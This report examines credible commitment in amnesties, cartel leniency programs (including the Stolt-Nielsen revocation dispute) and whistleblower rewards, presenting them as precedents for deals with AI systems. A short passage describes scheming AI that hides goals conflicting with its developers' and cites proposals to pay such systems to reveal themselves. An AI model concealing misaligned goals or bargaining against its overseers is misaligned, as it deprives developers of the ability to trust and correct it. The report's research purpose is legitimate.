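# Amnesties, defector rewards and surrender bargains as precedents for deals with AI systems

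## What makes a promise to an adversary believable

Governments, prosecutors and armies often offer mercy or money to people they are trying to punish or defeat. A competition authority may cancel the fine of the first company in a price-fixing cartel to confess. Armies have dropped leaflets promising food and good treatment to enemy soldiers who cross the lines, and governments fighting guerrillas have offered them amnesty for past crimes in return for their rifles. In this report, the offeror is the side that makes such an offer, and the counterpart is the adversary who receives it. A counterpart who refuses and goes on hiding, fighting or offending is holding out.

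In most of these bargains, the counterpart has to make itself vulnerable first. A company that confesses has handed over evidence against itself, and a guerrilla who gives up a rifle can no longer shoot back. The offeror then has what it wanted and may gain by breaking its word, because prosecuting the company or jailing the guerrilla has become easier. A counterpart that expects this will refuse the bargain, even when both sides would have been better off with it.

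### The commitment problem

The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem in the 1950s. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, a later printing) describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but once free he would have every reason to go to the police. Both of them know this, so the kidnapper can't rely on the promise, however sincere it is. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to give the kidnapper material for blackmail, either by confessing to something he has already done or, if he has nothing to confess, by committing such an act in front of him. The kidnapper can then release him, because he can reveal the secret if the prisoner informs.

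Business law has a milder example. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. A company needs this right to borrow, because nobody would lend to a company that creditors couldn't sue. Both the prisoner and the company want to make a credible commitment, which is a promise the other side has reason to believe because breaking it would be impossible or would harm the promisor.

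Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, applied the idea to states. War destroys things, so two governments that agree roughly on who would win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon, a political scientist, asked what stops them. One of his answers is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to misstate them. Another is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. (He allowed for a third possibility, stakes that nobody can divide, but found it less convincing, and Powell (2006) later argued that such cases are really commitment problems too.)

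Fearon's simplest illustration has two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Peace is therefore the obvious bargain, but without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can be sure the other will keep it. Repeated dealings normally keep people honest because a cheated party can retaliate later, but they don't help here because the cheated party would be dead.

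His account of preventive war is closer to the position of someone asked to disarm. Suppose, to put numbers into his model, that states A and B dispute a province that yields 1 a year, and that both value each year's yield a tenth less than the previous year's, which makes permanent control of the province worth 10. A would win a war today with probability 0.4, and war would cost each side 1. Fighting now is worth 3 to A and 5 to B, so any permanent division that gives A between 30 and 50 percent of the province suits both. But A is growing stronger, and from next year it would win with probability 0.7. A could then demand 80 percent, and B would do no better by fighting. Even if A hands over the entire first year's yield, peace is worth only 2.8 to B, against 5 from fighting at once, so B attacks now.

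In this example, both states are honest and fully understand each other's motives. A would willingly promise in the first year to stay moderate in the second, but nothing will hold A to that promise once it is strong.

In that example A's strength grows by itself. Fearon also considered concessions that themselves shift power, which most closely resemble confession and disarmament. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press them for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon says only that Stalin's inability to bind himself may have contributed to the war. He adds that the problem need not end in war if the two sides can trade the land in small enough pieces, adjusting the balance as they go, so the danger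 lies in concessions that cannot be made gradually.

Some AI researchers have recently taken up the same theory. They worry about a scheming AI, meaning one that strategically pursues hidden goals that conflict with its developers'. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying such a system to reveal itself and to help make its more dangerous successors safe. Potham (2026) observes in *Making Credible Deals With AI* that the system would know the developer controls what it sees, so it would have good reason to doubt that any offer was real.

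### When accepting beats holding out

How much trust does a counterpart need? The answer depends on how bad the alternative is, and a short inequality makes the dependence plain. Let p be the chance, as the counterpart judges it, that the offeror keeps its promise. If the offeror keeps it, the counterpart gains B; if the offeror betrays it, the counterpart loses L. A counterpart who holds out instead runs a chance q that the offeror catches it anyway. It gains G by staying hidden and suffers a penalty S if caught. The counterpart should accept when

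pB − (1 − p)L > (1 − q)G − qS.

The left side is the expected value of accepting and the right side is the expected value of holding out. Solving for p gives the least trust that will do:

p > [L + (1 − q)G − qS] / (B + L).

If a counterpart gains 2 by staying hidden and loses 10 if caught or betrayed, then G = 2, S = 10 and L = 10. The offeror promises only mercy, so B = 0. If the chance of being caught is 0.3, holding out is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10, or −1.6. Accepting is worth −10(1 − p), which is better only when p is above 0.84. If the chance of being caught rises to 0.6, holding out is worth −5.2, and p needs to be above only 0.48. A reward also lowers the threshold. If the chance of being caught is 0.3, adding a payment of 5 lowers it from 0.84 to 0.56.

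| Chance of being caught (q) | Reward (B) | Trust needed (p above) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | no level is enough |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.32 |

So detection and payment can each partly replace trust. An offeror with a poor record of keeping promises can still get takers if it is good at catching people or pays well.

The first row of the table shows that forgiveness alone may not be enough. With these numbers, a counterpart whose chance of being caught is below one in six expects to do better by hiding, so it will turn down forgiveness even from an offeror it trusts completely. Above that level, a fully trusted offeror does not have to forgive everything. To settle the matter, the counterpart would accept a guaranteed fine of up to 1.6 at q = 0.3 and up to 5.2 at q = 0.6. Imposing a fine also limits moral hazard, the tendency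 of a promise of forgiveness or reward to encourage the conduct it forgives or rewards.

Harsher penalties lower the threshold less than one might expect. In the example, betrayal means suffering the same punishment that the offeror promised to waive, so a heavier sentence makes both holding out and misplaced trust worse. With q at 0.3 and no reward, raising both S and L from 10 to 100 lowers the threshold only from 0.84 to about 0.71. However severe the penalty, the threshold never falls below 0.7, the counterpart's chance of getting away with holding out.

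Raising the payment also has limits. In the same example, a counterpart who sees a one-in-ten chance that the offeror is honest would need a reward above 74. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) calls the extra payment that distrust makes necessary "trust inflation" and points out that it can use up whatever the two sides stood to gain from dealing. Redwood Research notes that an implausibly generous offer may itself look like a trick. B and p are separate numbers in the inequality, but a counterpart who sees a very large B may well lower its estimate of p.

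The inequality also simplifies the counterpart to a single calculating party who is indifferent to risk and feels no shame in front of comrades. Its quantities are all the counterpart's own estimates, so even if an offeror knows that its detectives are excellent, they don't help it until the counterpart knows this too.

### Devices that make promises believable

Offerors have several ways to raise p directly:

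- Courts: a judge can hold the offeror to its word, for instance by dismissing a prosecution that breaks a promise.
- Guarantors: a third party, such as a foreign government, checks whether both sides keep the bargain or punishes the side that breaks it.
- Reputation: an offeror that expects to make similar offers again will lose future takers if it cheats the present one.
- Staged exchange: the parties divide the bargain into steps, so that neither must perform everything before the other has done anything.
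- Payment in advance: the offeror hands over the money or the safe passage first, and has less left to withhold.
- Laws that remove discretion: a statute fixes the reward or the reduced penalty by rule, so that no official has to decide later whether to honor it.

Courts are the most familiar way to make a promise believable, but they are least useful between armies, or between a state and rebels who do not recognize its judges. Parties without a court once exchanged hostages. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* retells the Norse myth in which the gods ask the wolf Fenrir to let them tie him up, promising to free him if he cannot break the fetter. No higher power can enforce that promise, so Fenrir demands that the god Tyr put his right hand in the wolf's mouth as security. The fetter holds, the gods leave Fenrir bound, and Tyr loses the hand. Fenrir had chosen the right kind of security but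 had not asked for enough of it, since the gods valued keeping him bound more than they valued Tyr's hand.

Reputation gives a party reason to keep a promise only if it expects to benefit from being trusted later. Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future opportunities worth more than the immediate gain. An authority that handles confessions every month would lose such opportunities by breaking its word, but a government negotiating the end of a war it expects never to fight again has much less to lose.

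When the parties do not expect to deal with each other again, they can sometimes create repetition by splitting one bargain into many smaller ones. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks being cheated out of the whole sum, so neither pays. If they alternate small contributions instead, each can test the other while risking only one installment at a time. In the inequality, staging mainly reduces L, the loss from betrayal at any one step. If that loss were 2 instead of 10 in the example above, with q at 0.3 and no reward, the counterpart would need p above only 0.2. But the method requires something that can be divided. Guerrillas can hand in weapons a truckload at a time, whereas a cartel member cannot retract the cartel's name once it has given it, and that first disclosure may be most of the confession's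 value.

If the offeror pays in advance, the counterpart no longer has to trust it to pay, but the offeror has to trust the counterpart to perform. This makes sense when the offeror can check performance quickly or can afford to lose the payment.

Discretion can also make a promise harder to believe. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, announced that it would give more aid to countries with especially sound policies and less to the others. It had not set the base amounts, and setting them would take judgment, so no country could have told afterward whether it had received its bonus. Schelling remarks that the plan suffered from implausibility. A promise avoids this problem if the counterpart can calculate the reward from a published rule, and the rule depends on something both sides can observe. Rifles and documents can be counted,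 while loyalty and full disclosure are hard to observe. This is one reason offerors so often pay for rifles and documents, even when they care more about something else.

### Amnesty, leniency, immunity and pardon

People use "amnesty," "leniency," "immunity" and "pardon" loosely, but the differences between them affect how much a counterpart has to take on trust. An amnesty is an offer not to punish a whole class of people for past acts. Leniency is a reduced or cancelled penalty for an offender who reports an offense and cooperates. Immunity is a promise not to prosecute a particular person or company for particular acts. A pardon is official forgiveness of an offense, usually granted by a head of state and most often to a named person after conviction.

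A pardon ordinarily takes effect when the official issues it, so little of the promise is left to break. Immunity depends on what prosecutors do afterward, and it may not bind other prosecutors, foreign governments or victims who sue. Leniency often also depends on someone's judgment that the offender cooperated fully, and that discretion makes the promise less believable. An amnesty is safer to explore because anyone can read its terms without admitting anything, while a person who asks a prosecutor for immunity reveals something by asking, unless a lawyer asks without naming the client.

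## Leniency for the first cartel member to confess

A cartel is a group of competing companies that secretly agree to fix prices, rig bids or share out customers. Customers see only the prices, which may have an innocent explanation, so competition authorities usually need an insider to prove that an agreement exists. The insiders are offenders themselves, and in the United States managers who took part can go to prison. To get one of them to talk, most authorities now offer leniency to the first company that confesses. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, counts such programs in 61 of the 66 jurisdictions it surveys.

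### From discretion to a published rule

The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice, which prosecutes cartels as crimes, adopted its first leniency policy in 1978. Klawiter (2019) recounts in *The U.S. Corporate Leniency Policy* that a leading defense lawyer had asked, unusually, to give the Division evidence of a cartel it did not know about in a major industry. Under the policy that followed, a company that confessed before an investigation began could escape prosecution, but officials could still refuse leniency, according to a later Department speech. Companies made about one application a year, according to another Department speech, and none of them led the Division to an international cartel.

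In 1993 the Division rewrote the offer, and the US Department of Justice lists three major changes. Leniency became automatic for a company that came forward before any investigation and met the conditions. It became possible for a company that came forward after an investigation had started. And when a company qualified automatically, so did every director, officer and employee who confessed with it and cooperated. This last change mattered because the people who decide whether a company confesses may otherwise face prison themselves.

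The US Department of Justice's *Corporate Leniency Policy* set six conditions for leniency for a company that reports its offense before an investigation begins. Among them, the Antitrust Division must not already have heard about the offense from anyone else, and the company must have taken "prompt and effective action to terminate its part" once it discovered the conduct. The company must also report the wrongdoing completely and keep cooperating. Only one company in each cartel can receive leniency.

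By 2005 the Division was receiving roughly two applications a month, according to an official quoted in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer* (Harrington and Chang, 2015). The Division had changed several terms at once, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from making leniency automatic. But that change removed much of the discretion that had made the 1978 offer hard to rely on.

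### The race to confess

Like a lone offender, a cartel member has to weigh the prosecutor's promise against the chance of getting away with it, but it also has to consider that a partner might confess first. Suppose a cartel has two companies and, as before, staying hidden is worth 2 to each, the penalty is 10, and the authority has a 0.3 chance of catching the cartel without a confession. The authority keeps its promises, forgives the first company to confess and punishes the other in full. If both confess at once, each has an even chance of being counted as first.

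| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A: −1.6, B: −1.6 | A: −10, B: 0 |
| A confesses | A: 0, B: −10 | A: −5, B: −5 |

Company A does better by confessing, whatever B does. If B stays silent, A gets 0 instead of −1.6, and if B confesses, A gets −5 instead of −10. The same is true for B, so both confess and lose 5 each, although they would have lost only 1.6 each if both had stayed silent.

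If the chance of detection is only 0.1, mutual silence is worth 0.8 to each company, and neither wants to confess as long as it trusts the other to stay silent. But if A thinks there is more than about a 14 percent chance that B will confess, A should confess too. An authority that catches few cartels by itself can therefore still get confessions if the members suspect one another. Harrington and Chang cite an experiment by Bigoni and colleagues (2012) in which leniency worked even though the players faced no other risk of detection. Presumably the players feared that a partner would report first.

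Suspicion of a partner also reduces the trust that a company needs to have in the prosecutor. Let p be the chance, in A's judgment, that the prosecutor keeps the promise, and r the chance that B confesses. With detection at 0.3, silence is worth −1.6(1 − r) − 10r to A, and confession is worth −10 + p(10 − 5r). A should confess when

p > 8.4(1 − r) / (10 − 5r).

If A is sure that B will stay silent, p has to be above 0.84 for A to gain by confessing, the same threshold as for a lone offender. The threshold falls to 0.56 if A thinks B is as likely to confess as not (r = 0.5), and to about 0.15 if r is 0.9. If A is certain that B will confess, A has nothing to lose by confessing too, however little it trusts the prosecutor.

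*The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation* (Chen and Harrington, 2005) gives the expected penalty when n companies all apply for leniency together. If the company that receives leniency still pays a share θ of its penalty, each company expects to pay (n − 1 + θ)/n of a full penalty. Under full leniency θ is zero, so each expects to pay half of a full penalty if there are two companies and four fifths if there are five. In the paper's model, once a cartel has collapsed and its members have no more profits to protect, their mutual silence can last only if the chance of detection is no higher than θ. Under full leniency, any risk of detection is therefore enough to make them race to confess.

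### Markers and private damages

Companies race to confess first, but one that has just found a suspicious memo may need weeks to learn what its employees did. The Division therefore issues markers, which hold a company's place at the front of the queue while its lawyers investigate. Scott Hammond, then a deputy assistant attorney general, told Vascott in *Scott Hammond on Stolt-Nielsen* that the Division asked for little evidence before granting a marker because it wanted companies to race in at the "first whiff" of a cartel. He accepted that a common standard with the EU, which asks for more evidence, would be ideal, but thought the low threshold worked better.

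After the company gets its marker, its lawyers describe what they have found, and the Division signs a conditional leniency letter. The company then hands over its documents and makes its employees available for interviews. This is a kind of staged exchange, although the company delivers nearly everything before the Division's promise becomes final.

The letter protects the company from criminal prosecution by the Division, but customers can still sue, and US law ordinarily entitles them to three times what they lost. *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the OECD (Lapenta, 2023), describes how Congress reduced this liability for leniency applicants in 2004. Under the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act, an applicant pays only the actual loss. If customers lost $20 million, the act saves the applicant $40 million. The other cartel members still owe triple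 damages, so the act also increased the financial advantage of confessing first.

### Whether leniency reduces the number of cartels

Leniency is meant to reduce the number of cartels, but authorities can count only the applications and the cartels they find, not the cartels that remain hidden. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) tried to infer the number of hidden cartels from the ones that the Division found. The study covers all indictments and similar charging documents from 1985 to 2005, which includes the 1993 revision.

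If leniency improves both detection and deterrence, cartel discoveries should jump and then fall. Suppose 100 cartels exist and the authority finds 10 percent of them each year. If leniency raises that share to 15 percent, discoveries jump from 10 to 15. If companies then become more reluctant to collude and the number of cartels shrinks to 67, discoveries fall back to 10. Miller found that discoveries rose immediately after the revision, even after allowing for the business cycle, the Division's budget and the size of fines, and then quickly dropped to their earlier level.

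The jump is good evidence that leniency exposed cartels. The fall is harder to interpret, because it would also have happened if the Division had stopped doing its own searches for cartels or if cartels had learned to hide better. Lapenta adds that the method treats discovered cartels as representative of all cartels, which they may not be.

Results from Europe were weaker. Brenner (2009), in *An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program*, examined the EU's first program, which began in 1996, using cases from 1990 to 2003. Investigations finished about a year and a half sooner under the program, and the authorities learned more about what the cartels had done. But the number and duration of detected cartels did not indicate that the program had destabilized cartels. Stephan, in *An Empirical Assessment of the European Leniency Notice*, suggests this was because most rewards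 went to members of cartels that were failing or had already failed, and most leniency cases followed or coincided with American investigations of the same conduct. The EU revised the program in 2002, and Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-On Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, finds that companies then became quicker to apply before an investigation had begun. Brenner's null result is therefore better evidence about the 1996 terms than about leniency in general.

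Laboratory experiments let researchers see every cartel, including those that nobody reports. Subjects play competing sellers who can agree on prices and then report the agreement in return for a lower penalty. Harrington and Chang cite five such experiments, which generally find that leniency leads to fewer cartels. In some, however, the cartels that still formed charged higher prices. Unlike a real company dealing with a prosecutor, the subjects also did not have to wonder whether the experimenter would honor the leniency rule.

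In theory, leniency can backfire. The most obvious way is moral hazard, but Chen and Harrington found a subtler one. In their model, cartel members are always tempted to undercut one another's prices. If one does, the cartel collapses and everyone may race to confess. A company that foresees this race expects a bigger penalty for undercutting than it would without a leniency program, so it is more likely to stick to the cartel price.

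Whether this happens depends on how much the first applicant still has to pay and how well the authority detects cartels. In Chen and Harrington's main simulation, with three companies, no cartel could form if the first applicant paid less than 18 percent of its penalty. Between 18 and about 26 percent, a cartel formed but had to raise its prices more slowly. Above that range, leniency made almost no difference. When they made detection a tenth as sensitive to price changes, a program that charged the first applicant 22 or 24 percent of its penalty made collusion more profitable than no program at all. Forgiving the whole penalty always made collusion harder. The range in which leniency helped cartels is narrow and comes from invented parameters, but Chen and Harrington point out that leniency in the United States is also partial, because the first applicant still owes its customers damages.

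Harrington and Chang worry that leniency applications can take up staff time the authority needs for its other cases. In their model, to punish a cartel without a confession, the authority has to hear about it, decide to investigate it and win the case. If the authority hears about 20 percent of cartels, investigates half of those and wins 80 percent of its cases, a cartel has an 8 percent chance of punishment. If handling leniency applications lowers the win rate in other cases to 50 percent, that chance drops to 5 percent. The confessions come mostly from cartels that are already collapsing, as they did in Europe. Leniency can therefore deter the least stable cartels while the most stable ones last longer, and the total number of cartels can rise even when the authority receives many applications.

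This is most likely when penalties are low and a leniency case takes about as much work as any other. It does not happen if the authority can process confessions with little work, or if it was catching hardly anyone to begin with and so has little enforcement to lose.

### The Stolt-Nielsen case

The Division has tried to revoke leniency for only one company, Stolt-Nielsen, which ran parcel tankers, ships that carry several liquid cargoes in separate tanks. *United States of America v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A., et al* (Kauffman, 2007), the opinion that ended the prosecution, sets out the history. In 1998 the company agreed with two competitors, Odfjell of Norway and Jo Tankers of the Netherlands, to divide up customers. Early in 2002 its general counsel, Paul O'Brien, found an internal memorandum that had been left anonymously on his desk. It weighed the merits of competing with Odfjell and concluded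 that "continued coop is preferable." O'Brien took his concerns to the chairman, Samuel Cooperman, resigned in March, and in June sued the company, alleging that it was still breaking the law. Management meanwhile issued a new antitrust policy, held compulsory seminars and made employees sign a promise to comply.

On November 22, 2002, the *Wall Street Journal* reported O'Brien's lawsuit, and the Division opened an investigation. Later that month, John Nannes, the company's lawyer and a former Division official, called to ask whether another company had already received immunity. None had, and the Division granted a marker on December 17 and signed a conditional leniency agreement on January 15, 2003. The Division promised not to prosecute the company, or any director or employee who cooperated, for their part in the cartel before that date. The company stated that it had acted promptly and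 effectively to end its role once it discovered the conduct. Neither side recorded when the company had discovered it.

Stolt-Nielsen then provided what it had promised. Richard Wingfield, the managing director who had run its side of the cartel, had already given Nannes his journals and tracked down a combined list of the allocated customers. The Division won guilty pleas from both competitors, and Kauffman found that it could not have convicted anyone in the industry without Stolt-Nielsen's help. Odfjell paid $42.5 million and Jo Tankers $19.5 million, and three of their executives served three or four months in prison.

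On April 8, 2003, less than three months after signing, the Division told Stolt-Nielsen that it had evidence of collusion continuing into the second half of 2002, and suspended the company's duty to cooperate. Wingfield was arrested in June, and the Division formally revoked the company's leniency in March 2004.

By then, the company and Wingfield had sued to prevent a prosecution. In January 2005 a federal judge, Timothy Savage, found that Stolt-Nielsen had not broken the agreement and ordered the Division not to revoke it. An appeals court overturned the order in 2006 without deciding who was right about the facts. It held that the separation of powers does not allow a judge to forbid an indictment, so Stolt-Nielsen could use the agreement only as a defense after the government had charged it. A grand jury indicted the company, Wingfield and Cooperman in September 2006, and Kauffman dismissed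 the indictment on November 29, 2007.

Hammond's account of the revocation makes the Division look less faithless. O'Brien's lawsuit had alleged that the cartel was still running, so the Division asked at the outset whether the company had stopped. The company said it had, and under the terms of the letter it would lose all protection if this was false. A competitor's employee then said that Stolt-Nielsen had carried on, and by the time of the revocation six members of the conspiracy had said so. They said Wingfield had met them privately, told them what O'Brien had found, and assured them that they only needed to be more careful. Hammond was also scathing about the company's internal inquiry. Cooperman, who had helped set up the cartel, ran the inquiry. The company disciplined nobody, and it let its executives go on meeting the same competitors without a lawyer present.

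Kauffman agreed with the Division that O'Brien's find in early 2002 counted as discovery. But he read "prompt and effective action" as not requiring every illegal contact to stop at once, and he held any ambiguity against the Division because it had drafted the agreement. He also found that the company had competed hard after March 2002. It bid for Sasol, a customer the cartel had allotted to Odfjell, and Wingfield refused to withdraw the bid when Odfjell's executives phoned repeatedly to demand it.

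Kauffman did not believe most of the Division's witnesses. Those from Odfjell and Jo Tankers had testified in exchange for immunity or lighter sentences, and Stolt-Nielsen's confession had given them a reason to retaliate. Hammond says that one of Stolt-Nielsen's own witnesses also admitted, before the April suspension, that the collusion had continued. In Kauffman's chronology, an employee, Bjorn Jansen, changed his story only after the suspension, when the Division had threatened to revoke his personal immunity.

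The opinion also relied on fairness. The Division had received everything it bargained for, and it had signed the agreement knowing about O'Brien's accusations. It never asked Wingfield or Cooperman for their side before revoking the agreement. Two trial judges had now held separate hearings and found no breach.

The Division did not appeal, because a higher court was unlikely to overturn findings about which witnesses to believe. Hammond said the Division would tighten the wording of its model letter. He said applicants want an assurance at the start, even a conditional one, so the Division would not raise the threshold for a marker or make companies wait until the end of an investigation for a promise, as some other agencies do. Hammond conceded that a company that had found wrongdoing and kept quiet might now worry about its eligibility, but said no other applicant had fitted that description.

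The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Will Not Appeal Stolt-Nielsen Decision* (2007) credits cooperation from leniency applicants with nearly $4 billion in criminal fines since 1993. With that much at stake, the Department had a strong reason to look trustworthy. Applicants could take some comfort from the result and from knowing that nothing similar had happened since 1978. But the appeals court had made clear that a judge would enforce the promise of leniency only after an indictment. Stolt-Nielsen waited more than three and a half years between the revocation of its leniency and the dismissal of its indictment, and by then the Antitrust Division had long since used the company's evidence.

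### Why applications fell

Lapenta reports that OECD countries received 58 percent fewer leniency applications in 2021 than in 2015. The pandemic explains only part of the drop, because applications were already 42 percent below the 2015 level in 2019. Later OECD figures, which cover a different set of jurisdictions and exclude the United States, show a partial recovery. Applications rose by 12 percent in 2021, 23 percent in 2022 and 58 percent in 2023, then fell by 20 percent in 2024. Compounding the yearly changes in that series puts applications in 2024 more than a third below their 2015 level.

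Leniency applications may have fallen because the policy worked so well that fewer cartels are left to confess. That explanation fits the fact that applications fell faster than cartel decisions. But Lapenta thinks it too optimistic, citing EU and US studies suggesting that most cartels escape detection and that the proportion has hardly changed in decades.

Another explanation, which Harrington and Chang warned about, is that companies have less reason to confess if they conclude that an authority finds cartels only when someone confesses. With two exceptions, every European Commission cartel investigation that led to a decision between 2006 and 2017 began with an application for immunity. Lapenta recommends that authorities put more effort into other methods, such as screening price data for suspicious patterns and encouraging individual whistleblowers, whom some authorities pay. Confessing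 has also become more expensive. A company whose cartel operated in a dozen countries may have to file a dozen applications, each with its own rules and paperwork.

Private lawsuits are the most disputed explanation for the decline in leniency applications. A company that confesses usually has little reason to appeal the authority's decision, so the decision becomes final against it first, and customers can then sue it before the other members. A 2014 EU directive made such suits easier but relieved successful applicants of most of their liability for damage done by other members of the cartel. Lapenta looks at nine EU countries that introduced private damages relatively recently. Applications fell afterward in most of them, but in some the decline had started earlier. Applications also fell in the United States, where the rules on damages had not changed.

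Bodnar and colleagues (2021) tested the effect in a laboratory, where groups of three sellers could collude and then apply for leniency. When the experimenters added private damages, applications dropped noticeably, though not statistically significantly, and cartels became more stable.

The French competition authority surveyed more than 60 competition practitioners for a study it published in January 2026, and 93 percent said the risk of lawsuits still deters companies from applying for leniency, LexBlog reports. Yet applications in France had grown by an average of 45 percent a year since 2020, under rules that gave applicants only limited protection from damages. Lawsuits may well discourage some companies, but they have not prevented applications from recovering in France.

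Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has urged the government to remove the deterrent entirely by shielding the first applicant in each cartel from all private damages claims, which would take an act of Parliament. This would widen the gap in the payoff table between confessing first and confessing second, and so speed up the race. Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed* reports that Maria Jaspers, who heads the European Commission's cartel work, rejected the idea in 2026, partly because victims would lose compensation. She also argued that the Commission often needs several confessions to prove a case, and that a bigger reward for the first company could discourage the second and third from confessing. The payoff table leaves this out because it assumes that one confession is enough to convict everyone.

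Two thirds of the French respondents favored a narrower version, in which the first applicant would be immune only if victims could recover their losses from the other members. The minority shared Jaspers's worry about later applicants. They also worried that victims would lose their easiest source of payment, since the company that confesses is usually the one most willing to settle, and that a company might confess in order to make its competitors pay all the damages.

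## Paying whistleblowers who report fraud

Leniency appeals to offenders because it spares them a penalty. An employee who has seen a fraud but taken no part in it has no penalty to escape. Reporting the fraud may end their career, while keeping quiet is usually safe, so the United States tries to make reporting worthwhile by paying whistleblowers. The government's adversary in these cases is the company, and the whistleblower is closer to a defector, someone who leaves a hostile group and helps the other side.

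### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act dates from 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army. It allows a private person to sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit, from a Latin phrase about suing for the king as well as for oneself. Congress made these suits more lucrative in 1986, and more than half now concern federal health programs.

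*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) describes the procedure. The whistleblower files the complaint under seal, so the government learns of it but the company does not. The Department of Justice has 60 days to investigate and can ask the court for six-month extensions. Most cases stay sealed for about two years. The Department then decides whether to join the case, and it joins about a quarter of the time. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue without it.

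Suppose a hospital overbills Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people over 65 and the disabled, by $10 million. The government can recover up to three times that amount, or $30 million. If the Department joins the case, the whistleblower gets 15 to 25 percent of that, or $4.5 million to $7.5 million. A whistleblower who carries on alone gets 25 to 30 percent, or $7.5 million to $9 million.

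Whistleblowers can proceed alone, so although the Department can ask a judge to dismiss a suit, it can't end one by ignoring it. The act also bars later suits that repeat the same claims, so colleagues who know about the same fraud are in a race to file first, much like cartel members. The work can be slow. PBS's *Whistleblowers win with False Claims Act, but does it actually deter fraud?* follows Julie Darity, who spent seven years gathering evidence against the medical company Bard, some of it from a laptop Bard had sold her.

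### Selling a tip to the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, runs a whistleblower program that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. If a tip leads the SEC to bring an enforcement action with more than $1 million in sanctions, the tipster can apply for an award, which the law sets at 10 to 30 percent of what the agency collects. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency normally presumes the full 30 percent for awards of up to $5 million, unless the tipster delayed reporting, took part in the offense or obstructed the company's own compliance system.

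An SEC tipster has to trust officials much more than someone who sues under the False Claims Act does. SEC officials decide whether to open a case, how much to settle for and whether the tip contributed. Congress limited their discretion by setting the range of percentages for awards. It also had awards paid from a separate fund, so they take nothing from the agency's own budget. The fund is financed by violators' penalties and held about $319 million in September 2025. A tipster who is denied an award can appeal to a federal court, but the court cannot change a percentage that falls within the statutory range.

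Other provisions reduce what a whistleblower loses if the reward never comes. A tipster who hires a lawyer can stay anonymous until collecting the award, and even then the SEC does not publish the name. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) reports that the SEC's April 2026 order granting that award identified neither the tipster nor the company. False Claims Act whistleblowers are less able to stay anonymous, because the court eventually unseals most complaints. Under both laws, employees who suffer retaliation can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. In the inequality from the first section, the fixed shares and the fund raise p, the chance that the offeror keeps its promise. Anonymity and the retaliation remedies lower L, the loss if the offeror breaks it.

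A whistleblower can win an award and still receive no money. In September 2025 the SEC approved an award to someone whose help had saved its staff a great deal of time, but it paid nothing because it had not collected any money in the case.

### Whether rewards expose and deter fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) looked for the person or institution that first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds. They started from shareholder lawsuits against large US companies between 1996 and 2004, dropped those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles on each of the rest. Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, auditors 10 percent and the SEC only 7 percent.

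Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where False Claims Act rewards are often available because the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too, and the sample contains only 27 employee whistleblowers. But the gap remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for how heavily each industry was regulated and how hierarchical its companies were.

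Exposing a fraud may also stop other companies from committing it. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, estimated this effect for four groups of Medicare suits, which settled for a total of $1.9 billion. For one group, the study used hospitals that nobody had sued to estimate what Medicare would have spent without the suits. For the other three, it used a weighted mix of other kinds of medical spending that had grown in a similar way, sometimes in different years. Medicare saved an estimated $18.9 billion over five years. In 2018 the federal government spent less than $108.5 million on its part in all such cases.

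The biggest group of suits concerned extra payments that Medicare makes to hospitals for unusually expensive patients. Tenet Healthcare, a hospital chain, had allegedly manipulated its reported costs to collect more of these payments. They totaled about $500 million a month across all hospitals when a whistleblower sued Tenet in November 2002, and then fell by more than half. A fall of $250 million a month adds up to $15 billion over five years, so this group probably accounts for most of the estimated savings. Medicare also tightened the payment formula at about that time, which may explain part of the fall.

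In *Fighting Health Care Fraud*, Leder-Luis (2026) also compared three ways of stopping companies from billing Medicare for ambulance rides that dialysis patients did not need. Civil lawsuits had no effect, criminal prosecutions reduced payments by about 20 percent, and requiring a doctor's approval before payment reduced them by 68 percent. A government that can cheaply check claims before paying them may have little need to pay whistleblowers for information afterward.

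The SEC program is harder to evaluate because it covered nearly all public companies at once. Berger and Lee therefore compared companies that had already been subject to state whistleblower laws with companies that had not. Among those that had not, a score that estimates the risk of fraud from a company's accounts fell by as much as 22 percent after Dodd-Frank, according to the University of Chicago's business school. The drop might partly reflect more careful bookkeeping by honest companies.

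### False reports and internal complaints

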